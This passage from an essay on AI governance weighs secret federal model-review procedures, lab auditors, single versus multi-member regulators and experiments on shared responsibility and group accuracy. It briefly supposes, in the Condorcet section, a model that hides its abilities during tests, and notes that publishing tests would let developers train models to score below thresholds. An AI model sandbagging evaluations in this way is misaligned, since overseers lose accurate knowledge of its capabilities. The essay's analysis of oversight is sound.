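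A company has less to appeal when the government makes a request than when it issues an order. Legion could ask a judge to vacate Lutnick's letter, but OpenAI had agreed to the delay, though it may not have felt free to refuse. The government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. If the delay had left a hospital without help against a cyberattack, OpenAI could have blamed the government's request, and the government could have replied that OpenAI was free to refuse.

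Even the companies wanted more formal rules. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on Fable's return reported that both companies were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written procedure.

### A procedure the public cannot read

The administration wrote a voluntary framework but kept it private. On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with leading AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a person familiar with the meeting who said that only a handful of companies attended.

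Leaks revealed only part of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It leaves out open models, which people can download and run themselves. During the 30-day review, even the developer's employees would have limited access to the model. Various administration officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

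This last detail matters most for accountability. The executive order at least identified the NSA director, by title, as responsible for deciding which models to cover. But the public doesn't know the names of the officials who conduct the review, how many there are, or what happens if they disagree.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September to enforce the request (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the documents that mattered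 most.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials declined to produce those documents despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages in its letter of 30 October, including a seven-page framework. For the framework, it claimed exemptions covering classified information, material protected by other statutes and privileged internal deliberations.

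Critics from different political positions objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, complained to Nolan about a licensing regime drawn up behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency that people could see and question. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether companies could share their models with other governments.

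### The government's case for speed and secrecy

Officials have defended these actions only briefly, but there are reasonable arguments for them. Any attacker who learns of a flaw in a public model's safeguards can exploit it, and a review by four departments could take weeks. Describing a jailbreak publicly would show attackers how to use it. Publishing the NSA's tests would let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold and would show foreign governments what the agency can detect. The reviewers also hold companies' trade secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

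The Center for American Progress sees a serious danger of abuse but accepts that the executive branch may sometimes have to act against a model and that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. Requiring a public hearing before every emergency order would be a bad rule.

The need to act quickly is a better excuse for skipping consultation on 12 June than for giving no reasons afterwards. The controls lasted 18 days, which gave officials time to write a two-page explanation. The government also already knew the models, because Anthropic had worked with it for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards.

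The administration has also kept more secret than it can justify. Hiding test questions makes sense, but a hacker would gain little from the names of the reviewers, the legal basis for their work or the number of models they have delayed. Officials had also shown the framework to several companies. That does not make it safe to publish, but it means the businesses under review knew the rules while the people who might judge the reviewers did not. The Center for American Progress gives an extreme example of what secrecy could hide, in which officials name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other.

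### Whom the new auditors report to

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

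The only reviewer on that list is the committee of the company's own board. Each company picks its auditor and presumably pays for it. The list includes no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government, and the auditors have no deadline. The arrangement has some value, particularly at companies whose boards have shown little interest in safety, because an auditor who found a serious problem would be telling directors who can act on it. But users and the operators of systems that an AI agent might damage would learn about the problem only if the company chose to tell them.

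Financial audits have safeguards that are missing here. American listed companies also choose and pay their auditors, who report to a committee of independent directors. But the auditors publish an opinion that investors can read, and since the Enron scandal a separate board under federal supervision has inspected the auditors' work.

The government side of the Accord is less anonymous than the August framework. A task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, agreed the dates with the companies, and reporters could name its three vice chairs. If the auditors prove useless, that could damage the members' reputations. But because the pledges are voluntary, the Accord itself gives the task force no penalty to impose on a company that misses a deadline.

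### One head or five?

The informal arrangements of 2026 left open what a proper agency should look like. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A single administrator runs the FAA, while five commissioners run the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 started an argument about whether five people should run the NRC.

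President Carter appointed a twelve-member inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its report that October, *The Need for Change*, the Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator. It had found serious management problems that began at the top. The role of the five commissioners was unclear, apparently even to them. The offices below them worked separately and shared too little information, and the agency concentrated on licensing new plants at the expense of safety at existing ones.

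These complaints were mostly about management, but they also matter for accountability, because Thompson traces the problem of many hands largely to duties that nobody has defined.

The administrator proposed by the Kemeny inquiry would have come from outside the agency and needed the Senate's approval. The term would have been long and would not have coincided with the president's, although the president could have dismissed the administrator at any time. The administrator alone would have made the decisions, but the inquiry also proposed an oversight committee of up to 15 people, with its own staff, to examine them and report to the president and Congress at least once a year. Its members would have included nuclear and public health experts, at least one state governor and members of the general public.

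A second inquiry, which the NRC had commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, also favoured a single administrator. Carter nevertheless kept the five commissioners and gave their chairman more power. Under a reorganisation that took effect in 1980, the full commission keeps control of policy, rules and formal rulings, while the chairman manages the staff. The chairman also takes charge in an emergency and must give the other commissioners a complete report afterwards. Carter also set up an oversight committee by executive order, but it did not last.

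This compromise addresses much of the argument for acting quickly. Under a similar rule, one official could have restricted Fable on a Friday evening without asking anyone, and would then have had to justify the decision to four colleagues who could read the classified evidence.

The main argument for a commission is that its members check one another. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, made this argument in a 2018 dissent about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director whom the president could not freely dismiss. He argued that this partly makes up for the lack of presidential control, whereas a lone director with the same job security has no such check. Commissioners can also publish dissents, and staggered terms preserve some experience when governments change.

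Colleagues later acted as this kind of check at the NRC. In 2011 all four of chairman Gregory Jaczko's fellow commissioners, two from each party, jointly complained to the White House about his conduct, and he resigned the following year. They had worked closely with him and knew more about his conduct than outsiders could. But colleagues also have interests of their own, and Jaczko's supporters saw the complaint as an attack on a chairman who wanted stricter rules after the Fukushima disaster.

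### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Defenders of commissions also relied on members being hard to fire. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Congress gave similar protection to many other commissioners, including those at the NRC.

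In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of misconduct. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. Lower courts sided with Slaughter, but in September the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision. After that, commissioners at agencies like the FTC could not count on keeping their jobs, even if the law required a good reason to dismiss them. The effect on central bankers was less clear because the Court had treated the Federal Reserve as a special case.

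This arguably increases accountability, because voters choose the president, and a president who can dismiss commissioners has no excuse for what they do. Kemeny wanted his administrator to be removable for much the same reason. A commission whose members the president can dismiss at will is under the political control Kemeny wanted, but it lacks a single head who is clearly responsible, since five people still share each decision.

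A commission whose members the president can fire may lose its most useful critics. No more than three of the FTC's five members can come from one party, but the president can leave the other two seats empty. Only Republicans remained after the president dismissed the Democratic members, and a commissioner who expects to be fired for dissenting has a strong reason to keep quiet. Congress could still reserve seats on a new AI commission for particular groups or parties, but this would do little to guarantee its independence. The president would have less control over a private standards body, but some other body would then need the power to dismiss its members.

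### What a small body would have to do

The procedure around a decision matters more than whether one official or five make it. Lutnick's letter is a useful test case because a better procedure need not have delayed it.

The government would first have to publish who takes part. It could do so now for the August framework by naming the officials who review models, the person who decides when they disagree and any outsiders they consult. Jassy may have had a good reason to contact the White House about a model that Amazon depends on or competes with, but people should be able to find out whether he did.

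Officials should also give reasons for their decisions. Within a few days of the letter, Lutnick could have published the legal basis, the general type of danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, while giving the technical evidence to Anthropic and to members of Congress with security clearances. The same rule should apply when officials act through a request, as they did with GPT-5.6. Otherwise, they will have a strong incentive to make requests instead of issuing orders.

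Someone other than the original decision-maker would also have to review the restriction. The simplest way is to have an emergency order expire after, say, 30 days unless a court or a separate panel renews it. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power of this sort, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. A company could then challenge the order before someone other than the office that shut down its product, and so could a customer like Legion, which took no part in the negotiations.

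The reviewers need to be able to do something about a bad decision. A court can cancel an order, and Congress can take away a power or cut a budget, but in 2026 only the president, who had appointed Lutnick, could readily dismiss him. Dismissal works as a sanction when an official defies or embarrasses the president, but it does very little when the official has done what the president wanted. A bad decision can then go unpunished even though it is clear who made it.

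## Does sharing a decision weaken each person's responsibility?

People who share a decision tend to feel less responsible for it, and outsiders punish each of them less if it causes harm. Whether they also behave worse seems to depend on the decision rule. In some experiments people became more selfish when others shared the act, but in others, where a majority vote settled the outcome, they did not. Most of these experiments test what people do before a harm occurs, whereas the problem of many hands arises afterwards.

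*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment, in which 72 psychology students at New York University discussed the strains of college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he seemed to have one, said he was going to die, and fell silent after about two minutes. The students could not hear how anyone else was reacting, and the experiment involved no joint decision.

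Of the students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the victim fell silent, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Those who thought others were listening said this had made no difference to them, so asking board members whether they feel less responsible in a group may not reveal much.

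Darley and Latané attributed the result to diffusion of responsibility, but also noted that a listener could assume someone else was already helping. This second explanation fits a warning that dozens of employees can see, such as an alert about an AI agent's network traffic, but it hardly applies to a board whose members vote in the same room.

With more listeners, the victim was almost as likely to get help, but it came later. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, about the same as for a lone listener. But 45 seconds into the fit, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, compared with none of those who thought four others were listening.

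### When one objection is enough

If any single member of a board can halt a release, each member can leave the objection to someone else. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, tested this kind of situation with 378 people at the University of Hamburg. Each had €10 and could pay €3 to make sure that a person with nothing received €5. Further payments added nothing. When only one person could pay, 56% did so. The share fell to 43% when two people could pay and 36% when three could.

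The recipient still gained from having more potential helpers. If people chose independently at those rates, the chance that at least one paid would be 56% with one person, about 68% with two and 74% with three.

People also relied more on companions they expected to be generous. Campos-Mercade told participants how many people in their pool of six had paid when deciding alone. Among participants who had paid when deciding alone, 60% paid in groups of three when their pool was mostly ungenerous, but 40% did when it was mostly generous.

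His model shows how a whole board of conscientious people could fail. Suppose stopping a dangerous release matters ten times as much to each of nine members as avoiding the personal trouble of objecting, such as a quarrel with the chief executive. Each would object if deciding alone, but on the board each is tempted to stay quiet and let a colleague object. In the model's equilibrium, objecting and staying quiet are equally attractive, which requires a one in ten chance that none of the other eight will object. Each member must then object 25% of the time, since 0.75⁸ is about 0.1. The chance that all nine stay quiet is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%.

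This is a weak argument for a single decision-maker, because nobody can be sure that the person chosen will be conscientious. With the same numbers, one person does better than the board only if more than 92.5% of the people who might get the job would object when alone. Campos-Mercade also reanalysed 80 bystander studies and found that in 48 of them, help was more likely to come from a group than from one person. One person did better mainly where more than about 80% of people would help when alone.

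The model leaves out discussion, but real board members can ask one another who is worried. A chair can poll each member aloud, as in the rocket launch, so nobody can approve a release by keeping quiet. But a member who dreads an argument may still say "go" and hope someone polled later objects.

### Eight mice

The students Darley and Latané studied failed to prevent a harm. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested whether people in groups also become more willing to cause one. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. They learned only afterwards that these were surplus laboratory animals, which the laboratory would have killed anyway.

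Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Anyone who chose the money received €10 whatever the others did, and if even one person chose it, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% took the money. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

People's beliefs about whether their own choice would be decisive seemed to matter. Falk and colleagues asked group members how likely it was that the other seven would all spare the mice, leaving the outcome up to them. Those who thought this unlikely were much more inclined to take the money (rank correlation −0.54). Some might have convinced themselves it was unlikely to excuse a choice they had already made, so in a later experiment the researchers asked 87 uninvolved observers for the same estimate. The observers' answers were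 on average close to those of the people making the choice.

Every group killed its mice, but mostly because of the decision rule, under which the mice survived only if all eight members chose to spare them. Even if sharing responsibility had no psychological effect, and 54% of group members had chosen to spare the mice, the same share as among people deciding alone, the chance of all eight doing so would have been less than 1% (0.54⁸).

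The later experiment replaced the mice with a donation to children with cancer and had 481 participants. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed a joint donation of €120, 58.3% chose selfishly, a clearer difference than in the earlier experiment (p = 0.004). Participants then learned the result and unexpectedly had to choose again. Selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups but by less than one point among people deciding alone. In a third version, group members chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. Once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them did too, and only two of the 30 groups kept their donation.

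Competing AI developers face something close to the mouse rule. If one company's release is enough to make a dangerous capability available, each of the others can say that holding back would change nothing. Anthropic's marginal risk analysis is a careful form of this argument. The argument can be correct, as it was for Falk's participants, who had far less influence over the outcome than they believed. A standards body could weaken the argument by binding all the developers, which a board inside a single company could not do.

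### Nearly two thousand voters

Most boards vote by majority, and the evidence on voting is more reassuring. *Voting and (im)moral behavior* (Hansson, Persson and Tinghög, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,983 people in total, which found no sign that voting made participants more selfish.

The first involved 574 students at Linköping University in Sweden. They could take 63 kronor (about $7.50) or give it to UNICEF for 20 doses of measles vaccine. Among those deciding alone, 21.1% took the money. Others voted in groups of 49, where the majority's choice applied to everyone, and 21.4% of them voted for the money. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an increase of roughly ten points, so an effect as large as those in Bonn would probably have shown up.

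In the second experiment, 704 people recruited online could take money from four charities. Those deciding alone took it from 51% of the charities on average, compared with 44% for those voting in groups of five, and the difference came from the men. In the third experiment, with 705 people, each voter in a group of five proposed an amount to take, and the middle amount was implemented. Voters proposed an average of 17.2 of a possible 30 tokens, and people deciding alone took 16.7, which is too close to count as a difference.

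The decision rule may explain why these results differ from those in Bonn. In the mouse experiment, a person who chose the money received €10 for certain, but would cause a death only if the other seven all held back. Sharing the act therefore reduced the expected harm of a selfish choice without reducing the reward. In Hansson's first two experiments, a vote for the money paid nothing unless the majority agreed. One vote mattered only if the others were evenly split, and then it brought both the money and the loss to the charity, much as it would for someone deciding alone. Group voting therefore gave people who cared only about consequences no new reason to be selfish.

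This inference comes from comparing two sets of experiments that also differed in country, harm and group size. Hansson and colleagues favour an explanation based on social norms, in which people expect themselves and others to behave better when they vote. Voters in the second experiment predicted slightly less selfishness from the rest of their group, but that difference could be due to chance.

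If the explanation based on decision rules is right, boards should worry about whether a director gains from the vote itself. A director who gets the same fee whatever happens resembles a voter in Linköping. But if the chief executive favours directors who voted for a release when it is time to reappoint them, a yes vote earns a reward even if it doesn't affect the outcome, as in Bonn. A secret ballot would remove that reward, but would also prevent an outside forum from finding out who had approved a harmful release.

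### How often one vote matters

Under majority rule, a member of a board with an odd number of seats decides the outcome only if the others split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, the chance of this in a board of n members is the number of ways the other n − 1 can split evenly between yes and no, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. For five members this is 6/16, or 0.375. For nine it is 70/256, or 0.273, and for 49 it is about 0.115. A board of 49 is almost ten times as large as a board of five, but each member still has about a third of the influence.

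As a group grows, each member's chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks much faster when opinion leans one way. If each of the other members of a nine-person board has an 80% chance of voting yes, a member casts the deciding vote less than 5% of the time. In Hansson's groups of 49, where about 79% voted to donate, one voter's chance of changing the result was around one in 120,000. These voters were still no more selfish than people who had complete control.

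In their second and third experiments, Hansson and colleagues asked voters how likely they were to be pivotal. They found no link between the answers and how selfishly people behaved, whereas the correlation in the mouse experiment was −0.54. The difference makes sense if beliefs about being pivotal matter only when a selfish choice pays regardless of the outcome.

These probabilities describe members who do not yet know the result. A forum that looks back on a release will want to know whether a particular member's yes was necessary. The answer depends on the rule:

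| Rule on a nine-member board | When a yes vote was necessary to the release |
|---|---|
| All nine must agree | Always |
| A majority must agree | Only if the vote was five to four |
| One yes is enough | Only if nobody else voted yes |

When one member's approval is enough for a release, two members who both vote yes can each say that it would have happened without their vote. By contrast, Anthropic requires both its board and its trust to approve certain Risk Reports, so neither body can claim that the other's approval would have been enough.

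A unanimity rule lets any member block a decision, so before the vote each member can hope that a colleague will object instead. This is the drawback that Campos-Mercade identified. Members would find it harder to justify relying on a colleague if the forum made clear in advance that it would treat every yes vote as necessary to the decision.

Ordinary people take the decision rule into account when they assign blame, although not strictly. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked 61 students at University College London to judge the members of an imaginary team that had lost a game. To win, the team needed players C and D and at least one of A and B to succeed. When C and D succeeded, which made A's failure pivotal, the students gave A an average of 6.95 out of 10 for blame. When all four failed, A got 5.75. When B succeeded, so that the team did not need A, A got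 3.69. An earlier experiment with 83 students in Jerusalem produced a similar pattern.

One formula that the researchers tested gives a member 1/(N + 1) of full responsibility, where N is the number of colleagues who would have had to act differently for her to be pivotal. If a nine-member board approves a release by seven votes to two, two other supporters would have had to switch, so each supporter has a third of full responsibility. Under a unanimity rule, each supporter has full responsibility. The students' ratings followed the formula only loosely. When all four players failed, the formula also gave A a third of full responsibility, yet A received more than half of the maximum blame. A board member who says that her vote made no difference can expect people to blame her somewhat less, but still substantially.

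### What sharing does to the people who decide

People's sense of responsibility for a decision seems to drop most when a second person joins in making it. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022), 40 people chose between gambles while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Sometimes they chose alone, sometimes with one other person or with four, and sometimes another person chose for them. They rated how responsible they felt for the result. The average rating fell by 0.76 standard deviations from deciding alone to deciding in a pair, but by only another 0.24 from a pair to a group of five. The brain's response to the result also weakened as more people shared responsibility.

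If directors react in the same way, cutting a board from nine members to five would do little to restore each member's sense of personal responsibility. Even under an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which two officers decide together, each could feel much less responsible. The evidence comes from only 40 people playing games of chance, but it suggests that advocates of small boards should not rely on size alone.

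When the group had chosen what they wanted and the gamble paid off, the same participants claimed extra credit, more so in groups than alone. When the gamble failed, they disowned the result more after deciding alone, so they did not use the group to escape blame in the way the researchers had predicted. People in a group may have had less need to disown a failure because they had felt less responsible from the start.

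In two online experiments with 125 and 496 participants, people were also more likely to join a group right after doing badly alone (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020, *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*). Before each of 48 lotteries, they chose whether to decide alone or vote in a group of five. About half of the participants almost always chose the same option, so the effect came from the rest.

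When people joined a group, they paid less attention to the likely winnings and to how much they might regret their choice. A board whose members thought this way would weigh the consequences of a release less carefully. But a bad result made people's next choices worse only when they were alone. An executive on a board that had just approved a harmful release might therefore judge the next model more calmly than if she were deciding alone, though she might also have learned less from the mistake.

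### Lighter punishment for each member

A forum can make up for weak feelings of responsibility by imposing consequences, but it may go easier on people who acted together. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) gave 1,002 Americans short stories about harm. In one, a climber knowingly straps her friend into a faulty harness, and the friend falls to her death. Readers of a version in which she did this with two other people recommended less punishment for her than readers of the version in which she acted alone. The same was true in stories where the death was an accident.

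The discount disappeared when the attempt to kill failed. In two further experiments, with 752 and 479 people, it was much smaller for acts that broke a taboo but had no victim. The researchers conclude that people divide responsibility for causing harm but do not divide bad intentions. Earlier evidence was mixed. Court records suggested that judges sentence lone offenders more harshly, but an experiment using imaginary robberies did not confirm this.

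Suppose a board approves a model despite a serious warning, and the model then helps someone kill people. Each director might receive less punishment than a chief executive who had approved it alone. If the model had caused no harm, a forum reviewing the approval would probably judge each director about as severely as it would a chief executive acting alone. With no damage to divide among the directors, the forum would judge what each of them knew and did, which is one reason to review risky approvals that turned out to be harmless.

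### From students to directors

Nearly all of these participants were students or people recruited online, and the money at stake was about the price of lunch or less. They were mostly anonymous, could not talk to one another and had no professional duty to decide well. Those who recommended punishments were judging fictional cases. A director, by contrast, votes on the record after months of briefings, among colleagues she will meet again, and a court may later read the minutes.

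Some of these differences should make diffusion of responsibility weaker on a real board. Recorded votes and legal liability tie a decision to particular people, and an expert may have professional standards that a student lacks. Other differences could make it stronger. Directors can have far more than €10 to gain from a release, and loyalty to colleagues makes it harder to object. Experience may also make it stronger, since the groups in the charity experiment became more selfish the second time.

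The percentages from Bonn and Linköping are therefore not reliable forecasts for a board. The arithmetic of pivotal votes is safer to apply, because it depends on the voting rule and how members are likely to vote, not on who they are. The finding that people feel less responsible in groups probably also holds as a general tendency, but the size of the effect on an expert board is unknown.

### Does it help to name someone?

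A decision owner is supposed to counteract this tendency. One experiment suggests that linking a result to one person makes that person feel more responsible, but mostly when the result is good. In *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* (Jaquiery, El Zein and colleagues, 2022), 500 people voted on gambles in groups of three. All three members had equal control, but only one received the result. People rated that member as slightly more responsible than the others, at 63.9 points compared with 60.4.

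The effect was larger when people rated themselves. Those who received the result felt about nine points more responsible after a reward than after no reward, but the reward made almost no difference to how responsible the others felt. A named executive might likewise be more willing to accept responsibility for a successful launch than for a failed one. However, participants in this experiment risked only missing a 50p bonus, and no one had to explain anything.

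Having to explain a decision may matter more than having a name attached to it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how having to explain a decision affects judgement and found that it can reduce people's biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

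For accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressure to justify something they have already said or done. Tetlock calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". Because people in this position cannot work out what the audience wants to hear, they have to think of objections from several directions and check their reasoning against them before they commit themselves.

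A decision-maker who knows what her audience thinks can take the easier option of agreeing with it. Tetlock's theory assumes that people generally want the approval of those they answer to, according to the summary in Psych Safety's *Accountability*. If she has already committed herself, she will probably put her effort into defending the decision. A company that names a decision owner only after a model has caused harm will get a defence of the release instead of the better decision it needed. Hall (2015) lists other ways accountability has backfired, including wasted resources and flawed evaluations of employees.

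What the person must answer for also matters. A forum can judge an executive by what happened after the release (outcome accountability) or by how she decided (process accountability), for example whether she read the testers' objections and looked for evidence against her own view. Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a decision when luck plays a large part. An executive who ignores a 5% risk of disaster will look competent 19 times out of 20. One who fears blame for any harm may refuse releases that would have done more good than damage.

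The review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* covers experiments that favour judging people by their process, but also points to blind spots in that research. Executives could learn to produce good paperwork, and a forum that checked only the process might then approve of a company whose models kept causing trouble. It would be sensible to judge each release mainly by its process and then compare the results of many releases with what the decision owner had predicted.

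Working professionals may respond to accountability differently from students. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It reports that accountability could push them towards information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, and did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information.

A member of a representative board usually knows what her constituency wants. A member chosen by a consumer group or by the AI companies can predict which vote their leaders will applaud. Each may be fully accountable to her own side and still think less carefully than she would if she had to answer to people whose views she didn't know. A single official can have the same problem. In 2026 Howard Lutnick answered mainly to a president whose general wishes he almost certainly knew.

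A board could avoid some of this by having members explain their votes to reviewers who belong to none of the constituencies and are chosen only after the vote. Members would need to know about the review before forming an opinion. Anthropic's procedure meets this requirement, since its two officers know in advance that the board and the trust will read their Risk Report. But one of the officers, Dario Amodei, also sits on that board and can probably guess how his colleagues will react.

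## Do larger and more varied groups decide better?

Groups usually answer factual questions more accurately than one person. The first few members provide most of the improvement, and later members help mainly if they know something the others don't and share it. The question of how much risk to accept may have no correct answer, so the case for having a broad board decide it depends more on fairness than on accuracy.

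### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement. His result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out, applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and members make their mistakes independently, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

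Suppose each member of a five-person board has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The majority is right if at least three members are. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, each with probability 0.6³ × 0.4², so exactly three are right 34.6% of the time. Exactly four are right 25.9% of the time and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With nine members, the majority is right 73% of the time.

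If each member is right only 40% of the time, adding members makes the board worse. The majority on a five-member board is right 32% of the time, and on a nine-member board 27%. Members could do this badly if, for example, the model had learned to hide its abilities during tests.

### When everyone reads the same test report

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to satisfy. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but people who have read the same report still tend to make the same mistakes.

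Suppose the company's tests point to the right answer 70% of the time, and each member interprets them properly 75% of the time. A member can be right by interpreting good tests properly or by misreading misleading ones, so the chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%, the same as before. But a majority of nine is now right only 68% of the time, and adding members cannot raise that above 70%.

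| Board members | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, using the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 66% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 70% |

When the tests are misleading, one person still has a 25% chance of reaching the right answer by accident, but a majority vote of nine people has only a 5% chance. The larger board would repeat the company's mistake more often, and a lopsided vote might persuade outsiders that the answer was certain. Such a board would gain more from a separate set of tests than from more members.

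Something similar seems to happen at the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. *The Fed Has a Groupthink Problem. Warsh Can Fix It*, published in The Daily Economy, examines the members' forecasts of economic growth between 1992 and 2016. Diversity of thought made the forecasts more accurate, but most forecasts stayed close to the model that the committee's staff had presented.

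### The price of less expert members

Three experts who are each right 80% of the time, independently, reach a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding two people who are right 60% of the time lowers this to 87%, and adding six instead of two lowers it to 86%. New members can help outvote the experts when they are wrong, but in this example that gain is smaller than the loss from lowering the average accuracy of the votes.

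This is a good argument for a small expert panel if someone can reliably identify the experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may mislead. It also describes the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by the competent. He argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the competent are, so the people they exclude could rightly object. The calculation also assumed that the three experts make unrelated mistakes, but three people who learned to test models at the same company might make the same ones.

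### Can a varied team beat the best individuals?

Besides voting, a group can combine its members' abilities by passing a problem around until someone solves it. Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that variety matters more than individual ability for this kind of work.

The simulated problem solvers were simple rules for finding the highest number on a large circle of random numbers. Each rule checked points at a few fixed distances ahead, moved if it found a higher number, and stopped when it could not. In a team, another rule then took over from the same point, and the search ended when no member could improve the result. Page (2021) says that a team of 20 chosen at random almost always beat a team of the 20 best performers by a substantial margin. His explanation, quoted in The University Record's *Diverse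 group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, is that the best problem solvers tend to think about a problem similarly. They therefore get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that every solver is reasonably capable and that the solvers are varied enough for someone always to be able to improve on an answer that is not yet the best. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. Part of the difficulty is that the result follows largely from its assumptions. In a large enough population, the team of top performers consists of copies of the best solver, so it gets stuck wherever that solver does. The varied team can't get stuck for long, because the theorem assumes that someone can always make progress.

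*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show whether or when it does. The simulations also leave out ordinary expertise. They use random numbers, so doing well on one circle does not help on the next, whereas someone who has tested ten AI models for biological risks has probably learned something useful about the eleventh.

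A narrower version of the argument, about variety in methods, is still convincing. Ten competent testers who try different ways around a model's safeguards will probably find more weaknesses than ten who all try the same one. Wallrich (2024) distinguishes demographic diversity, such as age and nationality, from cognitive diversity and from differences in jobs. Reserving seats for particular countries or interest groups would help with a search like this only if those members used different methods.

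### Facts that only one member knows

The members of a varied board know more between them than those of a uniform one, but they may never discuss that extra information. In Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. All three candidates had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and each rival had four.

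When every student read everything, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Together, each group's members still had the full description, but only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see which option is best only by combining what they know.

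The students had heard in advance that their colleagues might have different information. In one version, 25% of them preferred A before the discussion and 20% afterwards. All seven groups that chose A had started with at least two members who favoured it.

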